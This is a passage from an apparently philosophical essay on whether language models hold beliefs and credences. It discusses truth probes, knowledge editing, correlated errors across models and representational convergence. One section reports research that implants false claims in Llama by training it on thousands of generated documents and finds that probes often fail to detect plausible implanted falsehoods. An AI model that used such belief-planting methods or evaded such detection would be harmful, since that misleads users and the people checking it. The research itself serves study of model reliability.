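Even if the probe has found the right direction, the probability it gives depends on the probe's scale. A score of 1.4 gives a probability of 0.80. Doubling all the probe's weights and its constant raises the score to 2.8 and the probability to 0.94, but every statement stays on the same side of 0.5, and nothing in the model changes. The temperature setting creates a similar problem, except that here the scale is part of the researcher's probe. Researchers normally choose the scale by calibration, which matches the probabilities to how often the statements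 are true. An overconfident model's credences wouldn't match those frequencies, so a probe that measured them correctly would be badly calibrated.

The unlabelled probes are even less suitable for measuring credence. If a probe gives a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4, the penalty is 0.4², or 0.16, but if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty is only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the numbers towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model may be, and Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that such probes could at best reveal outright beliefs.

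To look for credences, researchers could tell a model that an urn contains six yellow balls and four purple ones, and train a probe to give "the ball drawn is purple" 0.4. The labels would be chances, so the probe would learn from cases where a sensible model is unsure. Success would show that the model represents chances of 0.4, as a belief-first theorist would hope. To show that the model has a credence of 0.4, we would also want to shift its activity part of the way along the probe's scale and find that it then accepts slightly worse odds.

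### Strength and stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to apply Leitgeb's idea that a belief should stay probable as other information comes in. They tested 12 models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion weights, on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Their probes divide probability among "true", "false" and "neither", where "neither" is for statements about made-up things, such as the city of Norminsk. A statement counts as a belief if "true" gets the largest share.

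The stability test pairs a belief P with every other statement x that the model doesn't reject and probes the sentence "Given x, P". P's stability is the proportion of these cases in which its probability stays above a threshold, set at the lowest probability among the model's beliefs. Average stability was typically 0.88 for beliefs about cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines.

A belief's probability on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability. This recalls Moon's example, in which almost nothing could shift Fred's moderate confidence that it would rain on a distant date. Dies and colleagues also took pairs of beliefs with nearly equal probabilities and had a simulated user challenge the model three times about each. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's answer moved more, on average, for the less stable belief, but the differences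 were small. The answer clearly moved more for the less stable belief in only 11 combinations and clearly moved less in one. The other 24 were compatible with no difference.

It is less clear that the measure detects real connections between beliefs. One city's location normally has no bearing on another's, so a sensible thinker's belief about Surat should survive nearly every fact about other cities. When a model's belief doesn't survive, irrelevant text may have disturbed the model or the probe. The probability of "Given x, P" is also not quite an ordinary conditional credence. On the logic that Dies and colleagues adopt, "Given x, P" can be true only if P is true, so it should never be more probable than P. An ordinary conditional credence can be higher than the credence in P, since good evidence for rain should raise Pia's credence in rain.

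At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs obeyed all the rules of this logic exactly, but typical violations were small. Making a pair's probabilities obey the rules took an average adjustment of about 1.5 percentage points for cities and 5 or 6 for the other two subjects. Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as estimates of how far the model's representations support a statement, not as observations of its credences. That seems right, and it means the near-coherence is a property of the model and the probes together.

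### Changing one fact

If Pia learns that her friend Tom has a brother called Nick, she can answer several new questions. She knows that Nick has a brother called Tom, and if Nick is a dentist, that Tom has a brother who is a dentist. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether models make such inferences after researchers alter a fact in their weights. In one example they made the musician Prince the brother of a man called Nicholas Carminowe and asked whether:

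- Nicholas had gained Prince as a sibling;
- the professions of Prince's siblings now included Nicholas's;
- the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, had also gained this brother;
- "Prince Roger Nelson" had gained him too;
- Prince still had his real sister, Tyka Nelson;
- his mother was still the same.

They built thousands of edits of this kind from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested three editing methods on models of the time. They counted only edits after which the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and only questions it could answer before the edit. Average scores ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. Models applied the change to another name for the same person at least 87 per cent of the time. The models did much worse on inferences. After edits by a method called ROME, GPT-2 got 27 per cent of the logical consequences right and 38 per cent of each kind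 of two-step question. Edits to well-known people and places were especially hard, perhaps because more depends on them. GPT-J, a larger model, got 54 per cent of the logical consequences right for facts chosen at random and 5.5 per cent for popular ones.

These figures suggest that the new fact had few connections, but the edits also did damage. After the same ROME edits, GPT-2 correctly answered only 38 per cent of the questions about things that should have stayed the same, such as the mother's name. It had answered all of these correctly before. Cohen and colleagues also examined a sample of its failures and found that only 27 per cent repeated the old answer. The rest were wrong or irrelevant, or stated that the answer was unknown. A surgeon who altered a few cells in Pia's brain might make her say "Nick" without giving her a reason to think anything else, and this would tell us little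 about how her ordinary beliefs are connected.

Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and started the question with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This worked better than any of the edits. For LLaMA, the average score was 29 points higher than with ROME, and GPT-3 scored between 78 and 90 per cent. So these models could draw many of the consequences of a fact when the prompt stated it. But the test shows how a model answers when told to imagine something, so the results bear more on conditional credences than on what the model takes to be true.

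A similar but simpler failure occurs in models whose weights haven't been edited. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which they called the "reversal curse". GPT-4 answered 79 per cent of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33 per cent of questions that named the parent and asked for the child. Models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the finding is still relevant to how weights store facts. GPT-4's weights seem to have held something more like a habit of going from the son to the mother than an inner sentence that works from either name.

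Size alone doesn't seem to produce better connections either. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that making models bigger didn't by itself make their answers more consistent, though extra training on code and mathematics helped. ROME's edits did spread further in larger models, however.

### What ought to change

The Prince example has clear right answers, but many edits don't. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that editing a model is a case of belief revision, and that philosophers haven't agreed on how beliefs should be revised. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should it conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else? If it learns that a new species is a vertebrate, its credence that the species is venomous should change, but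 even experts would disagree about how much. What follows from evidence also depends on what else the thinker believes, so a model might draw a surprising conclusion from an edit because it reasons badly or because its other beliefs differ from ours.

If a model imitates the many people who wrote its training text, an edit may also change the beliefs of one imitated character but not the others. Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few steps of ordinary training count as revising a belief. Training raises the probability of certain words after certain other words, and nothing in the model's earlier training taught it to treat such changes as new information about the world.

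Credences add a further problem. Someone editing a model to raise its credence from 0.8 to 0.95 has to choose whether to change its word probabilities or its stated confidence, and changing the word probabilities may leave the stated confidence the same.

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world to provide a clear standard for judging edits. They generated sentences about people and things from Wikidata, added known dependencies, such as one between where people studied and their occupations, and trained a small model only on these sentences. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who studied at one architecture school are architects, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. If the model is edited to state that Ann studied there, and it has no other information about her, its probability that she is an architect should rise to about 0.6. A statistical program fitted to the same sentences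 supplied the correct probability for each case. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones, and its answers to related questions became inconsistent. This is the nearest thing so far to a test of conditionalisation on a stored fact, and the model failed it. But the cause could be the editing method, the model's ability to keep its beliefs consistent, or the fact that it wasn't trained to have consistent beliefs, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish these with such experiments.

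### Implanting a false belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used better methods and got better results. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B and measured how deeply the model believed them. Some claims were plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to a new league. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One of the 24 was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F.

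The researchers compared three methods. The first put a persuasive text in the prompt. The second, a successor to the methods that Cohen and colleagues tested, made small targeted changes to the weights. For the third, another model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, as if the false claim were true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages.

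The researchers tested whether the claim affected the model's responses on tasks only indirectly related to it. They asked the model to program a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and they had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

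The targeted changes to the weights did badly throughout. When prompted, the model gave answers that fitted the claim even in distantly related tasks, but it often gave the claim up under pressure. After training on the documents, it mostly applied the claim and defended it, sometimes trying to persuade its opponent. Making another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer had almost no effect on its implanted beliefs. The absurd claims were an exception, as they were much more fragile under challenge.

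Slocum and colleagues then used truth probes. After either prompting or training on documents, ordinary probes classified most of the false claims as true and the corresponding truths as false. This is a problem for the view that such probes detect belief, because the prompted model readily abandoned claims that the probes classified as true. Perhaps the probes detect whatever a model currently accepts, including suppositions. In the earlier role-play experiment, however, telling a model to play Darwin hardly affected its probe scores. A text that argues for a claim may change more inside a model than an instruction to play a role does.

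A stricter probe, which the researchers trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, still picked out most of the falsehoods in a smaller model. It failed for all the plausible claims about events after the model's original training, and for three of the five about earlier events. The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the claims the probe picked out, because the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

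### Less content or worse reasoning?

Suppose an edited GPT-2 named Nicholas Carminowe as Prince's brother but could not say who Nicholas's brother was. It would be much like Mrs T, who could say that McKinley was assassinated but not whether he was dead. For a holist, a state with so few connections has little content, or at least not the content that Prince has a brother called Nicholas. On the strict version of holism that Fodor attacked, any edit that alters some connections also changes the content of every state connected to the edited one, so we can't even ask whether the model's other beliefs about Prince stayed the same.

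An atomist can say that the model's internal representations of Prince and of brothers still refer to what they did before the edit, if they refer to anything. On this view, the edited state has the right content, but the model reasons badly with it. The atomist can still deny that the state is a belief, because it has hardly any role in reasoning and action. Holists and atomists can therefore agree that the edited GPT-2 doesn't believe Nicholas is Prince's brother, though the holist's reason is that the state lacks the right content.

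The "Imagine that" test favours the atomist's description. With the same weights, LLaMA could work out many of the consequences of a supposed fact, so its grasp of "sibling" seems to have been good enough. The edit had failed to make the fact available for reasoning. A holist could answer that the association in the weights and the activity a prompt produces are separate states, and that only the second has the connections needed for content. This reply fits the reversal curse quite well. It also fits the suggestion, raised in connection with Helton, that a model's active states could be beliefs even if the information in its weights is not.

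Holists and atomists can both explain the results of the experiments with documents. Changing a single link left nothing that deserved to be called a belief, whereas thousands of documents describing a whole world around the claim produced something much more like one, as a holist would expect. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents mattered a great deal, and that claims in conflict with basic knowledge were the hardest to implant securely. An atomist would expect this too, because people also need more persuasion to believe strange things, and evidence for a claim isn't part of its meaning. When the retrained model and another model give conflicting answers about how hot an oven should be, it is natural to say that they disagree about the same thing, which strict holism can't allow.

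One result is difficult for both views of belief. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A credence of 0.5 would not describe this, because the model didn't hesitate in either case. Schwitzgebel would treat it like Geraldine's divided attitude to her son's smoking, and deny that there is any fact about what the model believes beyond what it does in each situation. A follower of Fodor would expect to find two contradictory sentences inside the model and a mechanism that selects between them depending on the task. Researchers could look for those with probes, if the probes can distinguish what a model believes from what it is only going along with.

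## Evidence from comparing models: what shared training data explains

Training Llama on about 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true was usually enough to make it accept the claim. Ordinary training text presumably influences models in the same way, and different companies' models learn from much of the same text. So when several models agree, their agreement may come from the same web pages rather than from separate opinions.

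The overlap is easiest to see in public datasets. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examined seven of the largest open datasets for training language models, all drawn from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. The datasets' makers filter the archive differently, so researchers can tell fairly reliably which dataset a passage came from, but separate teams often keep the same pages. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found that two datasets of Turkish text had 9.19 billion tokens in common. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish their training data, so we can only infer a large overlap for their models.

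### Making the same mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are right, so researchers look at the questions both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. For 349 models on another set of questions, which mostly had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

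Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Their measure uses the probabilities that two models give to each option:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and a score of 1 means they agree completely. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and the more accurate groups had higher scores. Harder questions raised the scores only slightly.

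Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how much models share. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the errors followed the letter rather than the answer. This pattern depended on one small model, though, so it can't explain much of what Kim and colleagues found. Mistakes in the answer key could matter more. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked as sharing an error. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes.

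When models make the same errors in forecasts, answer letters or a faulty answer key can't be the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is expected because any two forecasters who are both unsure will miss in the same direction. If both say 50 per cent and the event happens, both are 50 points too low. Without the same figure for human forecasters, we can't tell how much of the correlation is peculiar to models.

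A similar problem affects the best-known study of what models write when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each. To compare the responses, they used a program that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers were versions of "time is a river".

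Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared these scores only with the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally very low. Answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express quite different ideas. Still, pairs of answers to one request scored above 0.8 two or three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, so some of the effect remained. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5 per cent of 750 answers compared time to a river.

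Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, and people might well compare time to a river too. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that answers from different model families were more alike than human answers were. But nobody who writes that time is a river believes it, so this research is evidence about models' habits of expression. The shared mistakes on factual questions are better evidence of shared beliefs, if models have beliefs.

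### What agreement is worth

Suppose that five models each answer 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and we go with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

If the five models always err together, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, no more often than a single model. If they err together on half of the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right about 87 per cent of the time, halfway between the results for fully shared and fully independent errors.

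Correlation matters even more when all five models agree. With independent errors, a unanimous answer is right 99.9 per cent of the time. In the mixed case it is right only about 85 per cent of the time, because three-quarters of the unanimous answers come from questions on which the models were certain to agree.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

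k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent models. In the main test r was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many models of this kind we added, they would never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time, where nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Asking the models to reason in writing first made their errors more alike.

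By the same measure, groups of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people, depending on the sentences. So people's answers are also far from independent, though less so than models' answers. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli counted an answer as right if it was the most popular among 100 people. On an ambiguous sentence, nine models that agree with one another but not with most people may not be mistaken.

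Larger groups of newer models show a similar pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 of the leading models of mid-2026. On 5.2 per cent of the open-ended mathematics questions, every model was wrong, although a statistical model that already allowed for correlated errors had predicted 2.3 per cent. This shows that the models share weaknesses, but not that they share false beliefs, since each may give a different wrong answer to a question that is too hard for all of them.

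### Text, design or later training

Language models share more than training text. Nearly all of them use versions of the same network design, the transformer. Their developers also give them similar later training, and some models learn from other models' outputs.

Sharing a company or an architecture explains part of the similarity between models. On the questions that 349 models answered, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points and sharing a basic architecture by about 8. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither would still have agreed on errors about 40 per cent of the time, roughly three times the chance rate. On the questions that 71 models answered, sharing a company added only about 2 points. Goel and colleagues looked briefly at Mamba, a non-transformer design, and suggested that switching to it may not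 be enough to make errors more varied. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also found that models with three different designs went through the same phases of behaviour during training. The phases were also the same across different training data, so some similarity may come from learning any large body of text, whether or not the models share particular pages.

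Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing models from different families helps so little. They trained truth probes on 15 models and counted how often two models' probes both accepted a false claim. If the probes accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have a correlation of r, the rate at which both accept one is

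pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With one kind of probe, r was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. If each probe accepts 20 per cent of false claims, the formula predicts that two probes will both accept 9.8 per cent of false claims for the same family, 8.2 per cent for different families, and 4 per cent if their errors are independent. The measured rates for the same and different families were 9.8 and 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, the rate was slightly higher for different families than for the same family. Some of this correlation may come from the method, since probes trained on the same labelled statements could all learn the same imperfect proxy for truth, such as what most people believe.

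Later training seems to strengthen habits that a model already has. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied models that had been through only the first phase of training. When asked to continue "Here is a metaphor about time", one of these models produced varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, Llama compared time to a river 87 per cent of the time. Two other companies' models mostly chose a thief, but all three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Fortier and colleagues then tried adding an example to Llama's later training that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not start using the comparison when the example appeared once, only when it appeared five to seven times.

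The text used in later training still affects how varied a model's outputs are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 given the same later training steps but different data, and found that they lost different amounts of variety. Companies that buy or generate similar examples of good answers may therefore make their models more alike.

It is harder to measure how much models have learned from one another. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reported strong signs that most of the models it tested had learned from other models, though Claude, Doubao and Gemini were among the exceptions. One of its two measures was the similarity of the models' responses, which training on the same web pages would also increase. A single case in the data of Kim and colleagues is more suggestive. A Google model and a model from the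 company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Shared web pages alone are very unlikely to produce such a close match, though neither company had announced a connection.

Shared training text is the most plausible explanation for much of the remaining similarity between models, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. A proper test would require training models of the same design on text with no common sources, and *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that such complete separation is impossible for models of today's size.

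### Claims that appear often

There is more direct evidence that the frequency of a claim in training text affects what a model says. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models were much better at answering questions about facts that many of their training documents supported. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but the pattern was the same for every model family tested.

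Frequency also affects mistakes. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six older models who directed certain films, who performed certain songs and where certain basketball players were born. They estimated how well known each person or place was by counting the Wikipedia language editions that covered it. About 40 to 70 per cent of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were better known than the correct ones. Another 20 to 40 per cent appeared with the subject of the question more often than the correct answer did. For example, a model might name a film's producer as its director.

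The probabilities followed the same pattern. For films and songs, the model gave its wrong answer a higher probability when more Wikipedia articles mentioned that answer together with the question's subject. For basketball players this effect mostly disappeared, probably because so few articles mention a player together with a city. When Ni and colleagues used popularity to correct the models' probabilities, the average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.77 to 0.25. The original probabilities apparently reflected how familiar an answer was as well as how likely it was to be right.

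Shared training data could explain many of the mistakes that models have in common, even when the data doesn't contain those mistakes. Two models that don't know who directed a film may both name the same famous director, although no web page says he directed it. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would produce some falsehoods even if its training text contained none.

Wikipedia is only a stand-in for a model's training text, but the 2026 study *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* controlled the text completely. It trained small models on problems, half with correct answers and half with false ones. When all the false answers followed one consistent rule, a model preferred the correct answer to the false one only 47 per cent of the time. When they followed ten different rules, it preferred the correct answer to a given false one 90 per cent of the time. This increase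 came from competition among the false answers rather than from a preference for truth. The total probability of the correct answer fell from 48 per cent with one false rule to 39 per cent with ten.

### What people write and what is true

If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8, that could be its confidence that the claim is true or an estimate of how often people would write it. After the first phase of training, the model's next-token probabilities are literally estimates of the second kind. The two differ because people don't write about everything exactly as often as it happens. For example, people rarely bother to write that a banana is yellow, and *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green.

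Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time to distinguish three probabilities we could want from a model. A model that continues text as people would may say "heads" more than 60 per cent of the time, because writers favour the word. A model trained to make the best prediction should say "heads" every time, which gives the word a probability of 1. Only a model that reports the chance itself should produce 0.6. They conclude that to find out how likely an event is, we should ask the model for a number and ignore its token probabilities.

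This is a good argument against reading credences directly from token probabilities, but Kumaran's experiments showed that the confidence a model states can be a worse guide than those probabilities to whether its answer is right. The two numbers seem to contain different information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that a model evaluates its answer internally before anyone asks how confident it is, and that this evaluation explains much of the stated confidence that token probabilities can't.

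Some evidence also supports Levinstein and Herrmann's suggestion that tracking truth could help a system that only predicts text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as true or false. About 2.1 per cent of the events were false. If false events were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same article would be false about 0.04 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09 per cent. Falsehoods therefore cluster, and a model can predict the rest of an article better if it detects that something in it is false. It would then need to represent what is true separately from whether the writer is likely to get it right.

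We can look for this separation in popular myths. A chatbot that denies that people use only a tenth of their brains can still predict that a careless magazine article will say they do. This suggests that the chatbot represents more than how common the claim is. But many writers have corrected this myth, so the chatbot's denial might just match what careful writers say. A stricter test would use a false claim that nearly every text repeats but that a model could disprove by its own calculation. If the model then stated a lower probability for the claim and bet less on it, an estimate of what people write would not explain the change.

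### Learning from other people

People also learn most of what they believe from others. Pia has never measured the distance to the Moon, and she knows her date of birth only because her parents told her. Wagner and Abend themselves call communication a primary source of human knowledge. We still say that Pia has a belief about the Moon's distance, not just an estimate of what astronomers tend to write.

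People also find claims more believable when they are repeated, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that language models were similarly less likely to classify a statement as false if its estimated frequency was higher. So sensitivity to frequency can't by itself disqualify a model's states as beliefs, unless we are willing to disqualify many of our own.

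The reply removes an objection, but it doesn't show that models have beliefs. Pia can evaluate testimony in ways that a model might not. If she discovers that ten newspapers copied one press release, she should count them as one report, and she can check a forecast of a dry day by looking out of the window. In training, each copy of a claim adjusts the model's weights again. The makers of training datasets remove identical and nearly identical pages, but a claim that ten writers have put in their own words will still count ten times. Models might learn to discount such repetition, just as they might learn which kinds of article contain falsehoods. Experiments can test this, and the results of Ni and colleagues suggest that the older models had not learned it well.

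Testimony also makes people less independent. If Pia and her neighbour both expect rain because they heard the same forecast, their agreement is little more evidence of rain than the forecast alone, but they still have two beliefs. Similarly, we can use the correlation between two models' answers to judge how much evidence the second model adds, but not whether each model believes what it says.

### Sharing connections

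Holists have trouble explaining how two people could ever share a belief, but shared training text could make it easier to explain how two language models do. Two models that have learned from the same pages about clouds, umbrellas and weather forecasts may agree on much more of what bears on rain than Pia and her neighbour, who have led different lives. The content of "it will rain" might then be more similar for GPT and Claude than for any two people. This is an inference from holism, and I don't know of a holist who has defended it.

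Shared training data would not satisfy a strict holist, because one difference is enough to change the content and no two companies use exactly the same text. It could help a holist who cares about similarity. Grindrod and colleagues found that word meanings in their models became more stable as the amount of text grew, so a small difference between two very large collections might alter few of a word's closest relations. Fodor demanded that any account of similar content include something identical to compare by. The text the models share is identical, but it is a collection of words, and Fodor wanted identical contents.

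The studies of shared mistakes are only indirect evidence that models share epistemic connections. Two models could give the same wrong answer about who directed a film, one because it associates the man with the leading actor and the other because he is famous. To test for shared connections, researchers could take a claim to which both models assign a middling probability, add one piece of evidence at a time, and see whether the same evidence changes both probabilities by similar amounts. They would have to test each model as its default assistant, because a model playing a character such as Darwin may treat different things as evidence.

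Even a good result would concern only models. A model's connections come from millions of writers, while Pia's come partly from walking in the rain. Shared text may therefore make two models' contents more like each other than like hers. That would make it easier for a holist to say that two models believe the same thing, but not that a model believes what Pia does.

### Whether internal states converge

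Laakso and Cottrell compared small networks by the distances between their internal states, and researchers have since applied this idea to large models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They found increasing similarity even between image models and text models.

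Later work casts doubt on part of the evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, argues that common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger models even when nothing has converged. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from scrambled data. The trend in overall similarity then largely disappeared, but larger models still agreed more about which inputs were close neighbours. For example, two models might both place "it is raining" next to "it is drizzling" but disagree about how far apart the two sentences are.

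The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it can remove a real trend when researchers compare many layers and keep only the best match. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

Studies disagree about whether training makes models more alike inside. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.69 between unrelated trained models, compared with 0.46 for most pairs of untrained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for untrained ones, and concluded that learning makes representations more different. Both used the same family of measures, but the first study removed a known bias from its scores, which may explain some of the disagreement. Until researchers resolve it, a high score for two trained models is weak evidence that they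 have learned the same thing.

If models' representations converge, the cause matters to a follower of Fodor. Models trained on photographs and models trained on text share little training data, so a similarity between them might come from the things people photograph and write about. Inner states with a common cause in the world are closer to what Fodor required for content than links among words are. But people choose what to photograph as well as what to write, and many image models also learn from captions. *Displacement Geometry* treats separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

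Similar geometry would not settle whether two models' states have the same content. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that we can't say whether representations have converged until we decide which differences to ignore. Almost any two models will match on a small sample of inputs if we allow enough stretching and rotating, but models of different sizes can't match at all if we allow none. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says that the hypothesis has no account of what fixes a representation's content, so we may mistake a chance correlation for a shared representation.

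*Convergence Without Understanding* also reports that models resemble one another most in the layers that process the input, before they reach a decision, and that the resemblance is greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Two models might therefore represent "the barometer is falling" in much the same way and disagree about whether it makes rain more likely. An atomist would say that they have the same thought and reason from it differently, while a holist who counts what the barometer shows as part of the thought would say that they have different thoughts. Further measurements of the distances between representations would not settle this disagreement.
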